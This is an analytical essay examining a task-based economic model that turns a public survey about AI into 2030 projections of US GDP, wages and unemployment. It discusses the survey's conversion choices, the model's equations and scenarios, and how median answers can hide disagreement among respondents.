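
Using another question from the same survey changes the result much more. The question was what share of their working hours employed respondents spend on tasks that AI will do about as well as they can by 2030. The median answer among knowledge workers was 27 percent, compared with the 71 percent of knowledge work estimated from the eight tasks. Multiplying 27 percent by 0.62 gives an affected share of 0.17, below the modest scenario's 0.20, and reduces the GDP gain from 11 percent to about 4 percent.

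Korinek and colleagues call this gap common in surveys about new technology. One explanation is that people know their own work in detail. A bookkeeper may believe AI can do the books but also know that much of the week goes on chasing clients for missing receipts. Another is that people see themselves as the exception. The New Indian Express article *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most* describes an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 users of its AI system Claude, who worried more about junior colleagues losing their jobs than about losing their own. That question concerned layoffs, though, and people can reasonably think junior staff are easier to replace.

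Anthropic's employees show almost no such gap. They expect AI to be able to do 75 percent of their work by 2030, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, and 96 percent of them expect it to manage at least seven of the eight tasks. But many of them write software, which AI already does well.

The answer about working hours is closer to what the model needs, because it is already a share of work and doesn't depend on which eight tasks were listed. But it relies on people to judge how replaceable they are. An analyst could defend either number, or one in between, and the choice changes the GDP gain more than the survey's other conversion rules are likely to.

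### Time saved now and time saved in 2030

Korinek and colleagues treat each answer about time saved as a fraction of the original time and take the natural logarithm of the speed-up. Half the time becomes ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, and a quarter of the time becomes 1.39. They count "a little less time" as 0.8, which becomes 0.22. An answer that AI makes no difference counts as zero. So does an answer that AI slows people down, because a worker whom AI slows down can stop using it.

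The middle of the sample falls almost exactly between the answers coded as 0.22 and 0.69. With an ordinary median, a few respondents changing their minds could therefore move the input from one value to the other, and the GDP gain from about 8 percent to about 14 percent. Korinek and colleagues avoid this by treating respondents as evenly spread within each answer category, which gives 0.44, or about a third less time. This is a sensible fix, but the resulting median speed-up doesn't match any answer that respondents could choose.

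The question also asks about "today's AI", but the researchers use the answer for 2030. If AI tools keep improving, this understates the gain. At the pace of improvement in Merali's experiment, the median gain would grow from 0.44 in mid-2026 to about 0.73 by the start of 2030, and the GDP gain from 11 to about 14 percent. The question uses examples of tasks that suit AI well, such as summarizing a document, but the model applies the answer to every use of AI, including contracts and scientific studies. This overstates the gain. The survey doesn't show which error is larger.

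Beliefs about time savings strongly affect the final growth figure. Sacher and colleagues ran Anthropic staff's answers through the same model, and according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, time savings account for the largest part of the difference between the staff and public growth figures. Among people who use AI at work, 26 percent of US adults and 59 percent of staff report that a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI.

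### How well the public can answer

Most people have no practice at forecasting AI, but some of these questions are easier than others. Respondents who use AI at work can say from experience how much time it saves. Those who have never used it at work answered about "a worker" they had seen or heard of. Nobody has comparable experience to draw on when predicting how widely American firms will use AI in 2030, and few people know first-hand what it takes to win a Nobel Prize.

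Depending on the question, 12 to 21 percent of respondents chose "not sure", which is normal for surveys about AI. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024. WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts* reports that the public was unsure more often than AI experts on many of Pew's questions. Excluding the "not sure" respondents is better than guessing their answers. But the medians then describe only people who have a view about AI, and the others might have answered differently if pressed.

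"Never" is a strange answer to some of the questions. Nineteen percent of respondents said that AI will never write routine business emails and documents as well as a skilled professional, and 40 percent said it will never make a Nobel-level discovery. At Anthropic, no more than 2 percent of staff said "never" about any task, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Some members of the public may have been expressing dislike of AI, or a belief that good writing needs a human author, rather than forecasting what software will be able to do. The conversion rule reduces the effect of these answers a little, since "never" and "later than 2030" both count as zero, but a protest answer still lowers the affected share if the respondent would otherwise have said "by 2030".

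People who are more familiar with AI tend to expect more from it. TecnoAndroid reports that among US adults who regularly use AI at work, 56 percent expect it to manage at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28 percent of those who have never used it. Users may know better what AI can do, or people who already believed in AI may have started using it sooner. Either way, the median answer depends partly on how many people in the panel use AI.

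When surveys of expectations ask for a percentage, answers tend to cluster at round numbers like 50, which can mean "about half" or "no idea". Offering ranges instead hides the clustering but doesn't make anyone's belief more precise. The choices for time saved are also round fractions, and there is no choice between 0.8 of the time and half of it, which is where the median fell.

The researchers shuffled the tasks in each list so that no task had the advantage or disadvantage of always coming first. Shuffling can't remove the influence of the other tasks on the list, however. Bookkeeping may well look easier for AI next to a Nobel Prize than next to sorting the mail. For the last question, the reminder that a job search takes three months gives everyone the same starting point, but it probably also pulls some answers toward three months.

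Wording probably affects the answers too, as it did when the Census Bureau changed its question about AI use. "A working software product" can mean a simple phone app or a bank's payment system, and a respondent who pictures the app will probably give an earlier date. Korinek and colleagues report no test of alternative descriptions, so nobody knows how much the affected share would change if the eight tasks were described differently.

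The answers changed little when Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September. The implied growth rate for 2030 was 5.6 percent, compared with 5.4 percent in Sacher and colleagues' version of the August figures. The largest change was in the Nobel question, where the share expecting such a discovery by 2030 rose from 39 to 44 percent. Careless answers with no consistent pattern would look different, but a panel can also be consistently wrong. The answers about 2027 will be the first that anyone can check.

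### Values that no respondent supplied

The survey had no question about GDP, so respondents did not project economic growth, although Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* reports that the average respondent "projects" a significant boost to it. The survey did ask about unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. The model doesn't use those answers but calculates its own unemployment rate, which has a median of 4.6 percent in 2030.

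To get from five answers to GDP, Korinek and colleagues had to fill in the rest of the economy. They took four values from their substantial scenario:

- The reinstatement ratio (ρ) is 0.25, so one new task for workers appears for every four that AI automates.
- The elasticity of capital supply is 3, so the stock of machines, buildings and computers grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in what its owners can charge for its use.
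- Wage rigidity is 0.5, so half of the gap between knowledge workers' relative pay and the level that would keep them all employed remains after a year.
- Posting speed is 0.25, so growing occupations advertise a quarter of the extra jobs they need each month.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 in every run of the model, which means the economy switches only weakly towards tasks that become cheaper.

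The table shows how changing one of these values affects the substantial scenario, in which GDP in 2030 is 8.3 percent above the no-AI path. Korinek and colleagues calculated the figures for capital and wages. The figures in the other two rows are approximations calculated with their equations.

| Input | Value used | GDP gain with other values |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of capital supply | 3 | 6.4% at 1; 10.0% with unlimited supply |
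| Reinstatement ratio | 0.25 | about 6% at 0.5; about 10% at 0 |
| Substitution between tasks | 0.5 | about 9% at 1 |
| Wage rigidity | 0.5 | 7.9% at 0.75; 7.7% at 0.9 |

Capital supply and new tasks matter most because both affect how much capital the economy adds. When AI automates a task, capital does work that a person used to do, and GDP rises further if firms can get the extra computers and data centers without paying much more for them. In the extreme scenario, varying capital supply over the same range moves the GDP gain from 21 to 43 percent. New tasks for workers reduce GDP in this model because each one replaces a task that capital would have done, so the economy adds less capital. The model includes no additional value from new tasks, although in reality a new kind of job may produce something people want.

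The elasticity of capital supply and the ratio of new tasks to automated ones are both hard to ask the public about. A question about the elasticity would get few useful answers, and economists don't agree on it either. Korinek and colleagues chose 3, which is higher than past saving behavior would suggest for a five-year period, because investors all over the world finance computing equipment and builders can install it within a year or two. People might do better with a question about new kinds of jobs, and there is also historical evidence on the ratio. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that the US economy created about one new task for every two it automated between 1987 and 2017, which is twice the ratio used with the survey answers.

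Substitution between tasks has little effect here because AI saves a moderate amount on each task and performs only 12 percent of all work. Substitution mattered far more in Merali's estimate, which assumed a much larger gain per task. Posting speed and the answers about job searches affect GDP only through people who are out of work or stuck in shrinking occupations. In the substantial scenario this lowers GDP by about half a percent, so the fifth survey question hardly affects the growth figure, though it has a large effect on unemployment.

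The researchers also chose the starting point for every path. For mid-2026, they set the affected share at 0.14, based on data about what people use Claude for, and the diffusion share at 0.10, well below the share of firms that use AI. Multiplying the two implies that AI performs 1.4 percent of the economy's work. Bick and colleagues found a much higher figure, with people using generative AI in 6.3 percent of work hours, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable. If the true starting point is closer to 6.3 percent, more of the gain has already happened, and the same survey answers imply less growth between now and 2030.

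## How a task-based model turns those inputs into GDP and employment

Multiplying AI use by time saved gives a gain in total factor productivity (TFP). Korinek and colleagues start from the same product but also account for the capital that firms buy when AI takes over work and the time that displaced workers need to find other jobs. The extra capital makes GDP rise by more than twice as much as TFP in all three scenarios. Workers' slow moves to new jobs offset part of that gain and cause unemployment.

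### Tasks, workers and capital

The model treats GDP as the combined output of a very large number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Each performance of a task counts separately, so lawyers can review some contracts with AI and others without it. Total output Y is:

Y = ( Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) · yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

Here yᵢ is the amount of task i that the economy produces, ωᵢ is the task's share of spending before AI, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The model sets σ to 0.5, which makes the tasks what economists call complements. If one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the rest, purchases of it rise by only about 5 percent, so total spending on it falls.

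This limits how much AI can raise productivity. Knowledge work accounts for about 62 percent of wages in the model, or 37 percent of all income. If AI did all of it for free, TFP in the model would reach about 2.6 times its starting level and could rise no further until something improved the remaining work. Published estimates of σ range from below one to above one.

Either a worker or capital can perform a task, and firms choose whichever costs less. An AI system that reviews a contract by itself counts as capital, while one that helps a lawyer review it makes the lawyer more productive. The cost of the review falls by the same amount in both cases, so the TFP gain doesn't depend on how often AI replaces workers. But how often AI replaces workers does affect how income is split between workers and owners of capital, and how much capital firms need.

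The model divides workers into knowledge workers, whom Korinek and colleagues call cognitive workers, and everyone else, including builders, cooks, drivers and care aides. In the model, AI affects only the first group. This division is crude. Anthropic names nursing as a job that displaced coders might move into, but a coder who became a registered nurse would still be a knowledge worker in the model, because official statistics class registered nurses with other healthcare professionals.

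### Three sets of assumptions

| Input for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share (m) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion share (d) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per use (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share (ψ) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Reinstatement ratio (ρ) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search discount (μ) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Posting speed, per month | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

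Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4, 12 and 30 percent. A gain of 0.45 makes a task 57 percent more productive, and a gain of 0.80 more than doubles its productivity.

These values are assumptions about 2030, although most have some basis in current evidence. The affected shares span the low to high end of earlier ratings of which tasks language models could feasibly help with. The lowest gain per use is close to what field trials have found, and the highest is half of the 1.6 that Anthropic researchers estimated from conversations with the company's AI system, Claude. The automation shares of 0.50 and 0.75 are loosely based on how often users hand over the whole task to Claude, which is about half of conversations in its chat app and about three quarters when software calls Claude directly. The extreme scenario uses 0.90, on the assumption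 that agents working by themselves become the norm.

Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require fast adoption and AI systems that improve their own successors. The scenario also assumes that no new tasks are created for people, which has no precedent in the American data. New tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, and were later created at half the rate of automation. An assumption that works in the other direction is that growing occupations advertise the extra jobs they need five times as fast as in the modest scenario.

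### From 12 percent of work to 8 percent more GDP

In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of the economy's work, and people use it for 40 percent of that work, so it is used in 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percent, of all work. Each use yields a gain of 0.45, so the saving is 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.054, or 5.4 percent of the wage bill. Labor receives 60 percent of income, so TFP rises by 0.6 × 0.054 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. The calculation so far follows from Hulten's theorem.

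GDP rises by much more. Korinek and colleagues give an approximate equation for it, in natural logarithms:

GDP gain ≈ mda + (1 − ρ)ψmd − (1 − σ)ψmda − σ(s_K / s_L)Δr

Capital's share of income, s_K, is 0.4, and labor's share, s_L, is 0.6. Δr is the rise in the rental price of capital, which is what its owners can charge for a year's use.

The first term is the saving on tasks. The second is the work that moves from people to capital, minus the new tasks that appear for people. The third lowers the total because tasks are complements, so as automated tasks get cheaper, the economy spends a smaller share of its income on them and needs less capital for them. The fourth also lowers the total, because capital becomes more expensive when many firms want more of it at once.

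To find the rise in capital's price, the model sets the extra capital that firms want against the extra capital that investors supply. With ε for the elasticity of capital supply, which is 3:

Δr ≈ [mda + ((1 − ρ) − (1 − σ)a) · ψmd / s_K] / (ε + σ / s_L)

For the substantial scenario this is (0.054 + 0.118) / 3.83, or 0.045. The GDP equation then gives:

0.054 + 0.0675 − 0.0203 − 0.0150 ≈ 0.086

That is about 9 percent, almost three times the TFP gain.

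In a hypothetical economy with $100 of income, workers receive $60. AI automates 9 percent of their work, for which employers used to pay $5.40. Workers gain new tasks worth $1.35, so a net $4.05 of work moves from people to capital. New computers and data centers take over the old tasks, and the people who did them can do other work. The economy has the same workforce as before and more equipment.

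The supply elasticity determines how much more capital is supplied. A 4.5 percent rise in the price of capital increases its supply by about 13.5 percent. Capital's share of income is 40 percent, so this raises GDP by about 5.4 percent (0.4 × 0.135). The GDP equation is a rearrangement of the TFP gain plus this contribution from capital.

| Contribution to GDP, in logs | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
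|---|---|---|---|
| TFP gain (0.6 × m × d × a) | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.144 |
| Extra capital × 0.4 | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.202 |
| Total | 0.016 | 0.086 | 0.346 |
| Total as a percentage | 1.7% | 9.0% | 41% |
| GDP gain in the full model | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

In dollars, the full model puts GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion, at 2025 prices.

The part of the gain that comes from extra capital has to be paid for. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 times annual GDP, so the 13.8 percent of extra capital in the substantial scenario is worth roughly half a year's GDP, or $16 trillion, which somebody has to save or lend. Equipment also wears out, at 5 percent a year in the model, and replacing the worn-out part of the extra capital would cost about 2.4 percent of GDP every year. Subtracting that cost reduces the gain from 8.3 percent to about 6 percent. Computer chips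 lose their value much faster than buildings, so the true cost is probably higher.

### Why the full model gives less

The approximate equation overshoots the full model by less than a percentage point in the substantial scenario but by nearly nine points in the extreme one. For TFP, this is because the approximation is less accurate when changes are large. In the extreme scenario, the short formula gives 0.144, while the exact figure, excluding faster research, is 0.122 because tasks take up a smaller share of spending as they become cheaper.

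For GDP, a second error almost cancels this one. The approximation weights extra capital by capital's original 40 percent share of income, but automation raises that share to about 55 percent, so extra capital increases GDP by more. If everyone has a job and can change occupations freely, GDP in the extreme scenario is about 43 percent above the no-AI path under the exact equations, slightly higher than under the approximation.

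The drop from 43 to 32 percent occurs because some people are unemployed and others stay in knowledge occupations where an additional worker no longer adds much output. A model run in which wages adjust immediately gives a rough estimate of each effect. Unemployment in that run is 3.1 percent, lower than in normal times, but GDP is still only 36.6 percent above the no-AI path. So more than half of the shortfall seems to come from people working in the wrong occupations, and the rest from unemployment.

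### From a level effect to 15 percent growth

The affected share and the diffusion share each follow an S-shaped curve of the kind that OECD economists use to model adoption. In all three scenarios, the affected share starts at 0.14 in mid-2026 and has a ceiling of 0.624, which is all knowledge work, while the diffusion share starts at 0.10 and has a ceiling of 1. Because both shares rise together, their product rises faster than either one. The table shows the resulting share of all work done with AI at the start of each year.

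| Scenario | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4% |
| Substantial | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 12% |
| Extreme | 2.6% | 7.5% | 17% | 30% |

In the extreme scenario, almost half of the increase since mid-2026 happens in 2029. The gain per use also rises that year, from 0.70 to 0.80. GDP goes from about 16 percent above the no-AI path at the start of 2029 to 32 percent above it a year later. That rise from 1.16 to 1.32 times the no-AI path requires growth of about 13 percent, and the 2 percent growth expected without AI brings the total to 15.4 percent. In the substantial scenario, the gap widens from 4.7 to 8.3 percent, which gives total growth of 5.4 percent by the same calculation. In 1999, the best year of the 1990s dot-com boom, growth was 4.7 percent.

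The 15 percent growth rate comes from the steepest part of the curve and might not last. If the extreme scenario's curves continued, the share of work done with AI would rise by another 12 percentage points in 2030 and 9 in 2031, then more slowly as less knowledge work was left for AI to take on. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, whose essay Fortune describes, object to predictions that the world will be ten times richer in 15 years, which would require 16.6 percent growth every year. The extreme scenario comes close to that rate for a single year.

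Korinek and colleagues write that almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. That description fits the modest and substantial scenarios better than the extreme one. With full employment, their equations imply that GDP at the start of 2028 would be about 1, 3 and 8 percent above the no-AI path in the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, respectively. Growth during 2027 would be roughly 2.2, 3.3 and 7 percent.

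Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are increasing. A year of 7 percent growth would be easy to notice, but the modest and substantial scenarios differ by only about one percentage point in 2027. The government revised its growth figure for a single quarter of 2026 by almost that much, and a recession or a change in trade policy could easily hide the difference. Direct measures of how much work people do with AI would probably show sooner which of the two scenarios is closer to reality.

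### How workers lose jobs and find new ones

| Outcome at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Knowledge workers' wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Knowledge jobs, change since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
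| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

When AI automates part of an occupation's work, employers want fewer people in it at the current wage. As the economy gets richer, people want more of everything, including buildings, meals and care, which AI doesn't make easier to produce. Demand for workers therefore rises in the occupations that provide them. If people could change occupations instantly, everyone would earn the same wage and nobody would be out of work for long.

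The model slows this down in two ways. First, wages close only half of the gap to their full-employment level in a year. Until wages have fallen far enough, employers have more staff than they want. They start by not replacing people who leave, and lay people off only if that isn't enough.

In normal times, 0.63 percent of knowledge workers leave their jobs each month, or about 7 percent a year. The substantial scenario removes 3.9 percent of knowledge jobs over three and a half years, so employers could probably make that reduction with few layoffs. Unemployment still rises, because people who leave a job for ordinary reasons find fewer openings in the occupations they know.

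The second brake is the search discount. The lower it is, the harder it is for an unemployed accountant to find work as an electrician. Korinek and colleagues set it below its normal value in the substantial and extreme scenarios, partly because managers and professionals who find work after unemployment find it outside knowledge work only 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for sales and office workers. The team also expects moving to be harder when many people try it at once; growing occupations need time to recruit and train people.

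In Anthropic's head counts for the substantial scenario, 622 of every 1,000 workers do knowledge work in 2026. By 2030, 25 of them have lost that work; 18 have moved to the other group and 7 still need to. In the extreme scenario, nearly 14 percent of all workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026).

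In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that the model overstates how hard this adjustment is. As accountants retire, young people can choose nursing over accounting, so the workforce shifts without anyone having to retrain or become unemployed. In the model, however, everyone who changes groups passes through unemployment, and new workers join the two groups in proportion to their current size.

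Retirement and entry may do more by 2030 than Tabarrok thinks. He concedes that they won't do much, but the model's own figures imply that about 5 percent of workers leave the labor force each year. The rate for knowledge workers is probably lower, but even at 3 percent a year, about a tenth of them would leave by 2030. If new workers avoided the shrinking occupations, these departures would more than account for the 3.9 percent decline in the substantial scenario, but not for a decline of 21.5 percent.

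The model understates the losses of people who lose their jobs. It assumes that anyone who moves to the other group immediately earns that group's full wage, which in the extreme scenario is a third higher than it would have been without AI. Studies of displaced workers find that they typically take pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent in their next job, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation. Anthropic acknowledges that the model doesn't track individual workers and gives only a rough picture of their losses from displacement.

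### Who receives the extra income

Workers' share of income falls in every scenario because capital takes over work that employers used to pay people to do. In the substantial scenario, it falls by about four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the United States over the four decades after 1980.

Workers receive a smaller share of a larger total, so their combined income can hold steady. In the extreme scenario, they receive 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger than it would be without AI. That is about 60 percent of the no-AI economy, which is what they would have earned anyway. All of the extra GDP goes to the owners of capital. The total pay of knowledge occupations falls by 31 percent, and other workers gain nearly as much in total as knowledge workers lose. Keeping knowledge workers' income at its no-AI level would take transfers of about 9 percent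 of GDP, roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare.

Tabarrok ran the model's code over a ten-year horizon and found that only the modest scenario would require any net transfer to workers as a group. That result assumes AI stays confined to knowledge work for the whole decade. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they doubt that assumption will hold.

### How easily the economy adds capital

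A low elasticity of capital supply reduces the gain in GDP, but it affects wages much more.

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: GDP compared with no AI | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
| Substantial: average wage compared with no AI | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Extreme: GDP compared with no AI | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
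| Extreme: average wage compared with no AI | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |

Workers receive most of the benefit of higher productivity when capital is plentiful, because its owners can't charge much more for it. If capital is scarce, workers lose tasks to machines and the machines' owners keep the gain. AI switches from lowering the average wage to raising it when the elasticity of capital supply is somewhere between 1 and 3.

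Workers do worst when AI replaces many of them but saves little on each task. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. Korinek and colleagues tried a version of it that takes AI abilities, adoption and savings from the substantial scenario, and the automation share, search discount and lack of new tasks from the extreme one. They set the elasticity to 1. GDP still rises by 7.2 percent, but total labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Compensating knowledge workers would use up 84 percent of the economy's gain.

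The central elasticity of 3 is half of an estimate for the very long run, when people have had decades to build up savings. In the extreme scenario, it implies a capital stock 56 percent larger than without AI. Since the stock without AI is 3.5 times annual GDP, the extra capital is worth about two years of GDP, or some $66 trillion, most of which would have to be added in 2028 and 2029. Ordinary investment in the model, which replaces worn-out capital and keeps up with normal growth, is about $8 trillion a year. The model assumes that foreign investors can supply part of the money, but it does not include a test of whether they would, or whether so much could be built so fast. Even an elasticity of 1 requires extra capital worth more than a year's GDP. The lower GDP figure of 21 percent therefore deserves at least as much attention as the headline 32 percent.

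### How quickly wages adjust

How quickly wages adjust has a modest effect on GDP but largely determines whether knowledge workers are hurt by lower pay or by unemployment. The table shows the extreme scenario. The last column is calculated from the changes in wages and employment.

| Time for half of the wage gap to close | GDP | Knowledge workers' wages | Their unemployment rate | Their total pay |
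|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (wages adjust at once) | +36.6% | −42.2% | 2.6% | about −43% |
| 1 year (central value) | +32.4% | −11.5% | 17.9% | about −31% |
| 2.4 years | +30.5% | −2.9% | 21.7% | about −28% |
| 7 years | +29.2% | +2.8% | 24.0% | about −27% |

If wages adjust at once, almost every knowledge worker stays employed, but at 42 percent less pay. If wages adjust slowly, nearly a quarter of knowledge workers are out of work, while the rest lose no pay. The group's total pay falls less when wages adjust slowly, because employers' demand for knowledge workers isn't very sensitive to wages, so a 10 percent pay cut saves fewer than 10 percent of jobs.

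There is no agreed value for this speed. Most employers reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it, which supports the slowest case, but wages for new hires are far more flexible. Korinek and colleagues chose one year because employers do cut pay when a shock is large and obvious, as many did in 2009 and 2020. However, the cuts in the extreme scenario go well beyond those in 2009 and 2020, and its headline unemployment rate of 11.9 percent could range from 3.1 to 15.2 percent depending on the speed chosen. The choice matters much less in the substantial scenario, where moving from the central value to the slowest case raises total unemployment from 4.6 to 5.2 percent.

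### Why faster research adds so little

In the model, AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, but by 2030 this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.07, 0.20 and 0.61 percent in the three scenarios. These increases may look surprisingly small to the many people who expect AI's largest economic effect to come from faster science.

In the model, the country spends a set share of GDP on research each year, rising from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030 whether or not AI arrives. If AI makes the economy 32 percent larger, the research budget is also 32 percent larger. This raises the yearly growth of ideas from 1.67 percent to about 2 percent, which adds little to the stock of ideas over a few years. New ideas also become harder to find as easy ones run out. If research spending stayed at the extreme scenario's higher level, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent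 larger, but that would take decades.

In the model, AI therefore helps researchers only as much as it helps the average producer. Research relies far more on knowledge work than building or farming does, and AI companies already use AI heavily in their own research. But a chemist still has to run experiments, and a drug trial still takes years. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer told them they may be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

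The model also has no feedback from new ideas to AI, although better research could produce better AI, which would then do more research. The researchers instead set the gain per use in advance as a straight line, and any self-improvement by AI is part of that line. This assumption rules out the runaway growth that appears in some other models.

### Robots, demand and policy

The model assumes that AI does not automate the occupations that absorb displaced knowledge workers. If robots became able to lay bricks or care for patients during these years, GDP could rise further, but builders and care aides would face the same pressure as accountants. Displaced workers would then have fewer places to go, and the 34 percent wage gain for the second group in the extreme scenario would probably shrink or disappear.

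As Fortune points out, the model calculates how much the economy can produce and assumes that someone buys it. In an ordinary recession, people who lose their jobs spend less, which leads businesses to lay off more workers. The extreme scenario seems especially exposed to this because nearly 12 percent of workers are unemployed and all the extra income goes to owners of capital, who tend to spend less of each additional dollar. GDP could fall well short of 32 percent even if AI worked exactly as assumed. On the other hand, several reviewers noted that the model leaves out spending on building data centers, which raises GDP before the data centers make anyone more productive.

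In all three scenarios, governments do nothing in response to AI. They could pay displaced workers, which would support spending, or they could slow AI down. Axios mentions opposition to data centers and demands for a pause in AI development as obstacles missing from the scenarios. The model also excludes financial crises and catastrophes caused by AI itself. Most of these omissions matter little for a gain of 1.6 percent. But the extreme scenario assumes mass unemployment and a third more output within four years, and it is hard to believe that this would happen without any government response, public opposition, financial crisis or AI-caused catastrophe.

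## What a median answer hides about extreme answers

The claim that Americans' expectations match the substantial scenario comes from two calculations. In their introduction, Korinek and colleagues describe a single run of the model with the median answer to each question as input. Their published results are instead the medians of 3,259 runs, one for each person who answered all five questions.

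| Outcome at the start of 2030 | One run on the median answers | Median of 3,259 runs | Middle half of the runs | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | about +10% | +8.6% | +3% to +19% | +8.3% |
| GDP growth | about 6.5% | 5.3% | 3% to 10% | 5.4% |
| Knowledge jobs, change since mid-2026 | about −5% | −4.2% | −9% to −1% | −3.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | about 5% | 4.6% | 4% to 6% | 4.6% |

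The GDP and unemployment figures for the single run on the median answers are the ones Anthropic gives for "the typical respondent". The growth and jobs figures for that run are approximations calculated with the model's equations, assuming that people can change occupations freely.

Both calculations give results close to the substantial scenario, partly because two differences offset each other. AI has a wider reach in the median answers than in the scenario, with an affected share of 0.44 compared with 0.30, so the rise in total factor productivity (TFP) is nearly 50 percent larger. But in the median answers AI replaces the worker in 47 percent of its uses, compared with 75 percent in the scenario, so firms need less extra capital for each use. The median respondent's labor share is also higher, at 57.2 percent compared with 56.1 percent.

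The range for the middle half of the runs shows how much people disagree. In a quarter of the runs, GDP is less than 3 percent above the no-AI path, and in another quarter it is more than 19 percent above. An article that reports only the median of 8.6 percent leaves out both groups of runs.

### The typical respondent doesn't exist

No respondent gave all five median answers, and four of the medians, including the one for time saved, weren't answers anyone could have given. More importantly, a respondent who gave the middle answer on AI's abilities may have given a very high or very low one on time savings.

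The published medians don't describe a single economy either. Each is a correct median, but the run with the median GDP is not the run with the median wage. If GDP were 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, the labor share 57.2 percent and unemployment 4.6 percent, the average wage would have to be about 4.4 percent above its no-AI path, but the published median is 2.6 percent. The same arithmetic gives the correct 2.1 percent for the substantial scenario, which is a single run.

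### The same answers in different combinations

The table shows a small example of what can go wrong. Three respondents each give an affected share (m), a diffusion share (d) and a gain per use (a). Multiplying a respondent's three numbers gives the saving as a fraction of the wage bill, which largely determines the effect on GDP. In the first row, one respondent's answers match the modest scenario, another's the substantial and the third's the extreme. The other two rows contain the same nine answers, divided differently among the respondents.

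| Who gives which answers | First person | Second person | Third person | Median product | Mean product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High answers go together | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.012 | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.054 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.054 | 0.102 |
| First reshuffle | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.054 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.048 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Second reshuffle | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.096 | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.036 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.059 |

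The median answers are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45 in every row. In the first row, one person in three expects a saving of 24 percent of the wage bill. After the first reshuffle, nobody expects a saving of more than 6 percent, and the mean has almost halved. A table of the answers to each question separately would be identical in both cases, so readers couldn't tell from it whether a third of the group expects an economic transformation or nobody does.

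The second reshuffle also changes the middle view. The product of the median answers is still 0.054, but the median of the three people's own products is 0.045, so running the model on the median answers would overstate the middle view by a fifth.

This problem arises only when people disagree on at least two questions. If they disagreed only about adoption, a higher answer would always mean higher GDP, so the person with the median answer would also have the median result. The same is true when people rank in the same order on every question, as in the first row. Otherwise, the result calculated from the median answers can be higher or lower than the median result.

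The share of people who expect extreme growth therefore depends on how their answers are correlated. Suppose a large group splits evenly between the three values on each of three questions. If high answers always go together, a third of the group gives the high answer to all three. If the answers are unrelated, only 1 in 27 does, or about 4 percent.

There is reason to expect some correlation between answers, since people who use AI at work have seen it save time and also tend to expect more from it by 2030. But someone can be optimistic on one question and cautious on the next without contradiction. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told NPR that AI will get "really, really good" but will make its way into the economy more slowly. Combining the extreme scenario's affected share and gain per use with the modest scenario's diffusion share of 0.2 gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, a third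 of the extreme scenario's 0.24.

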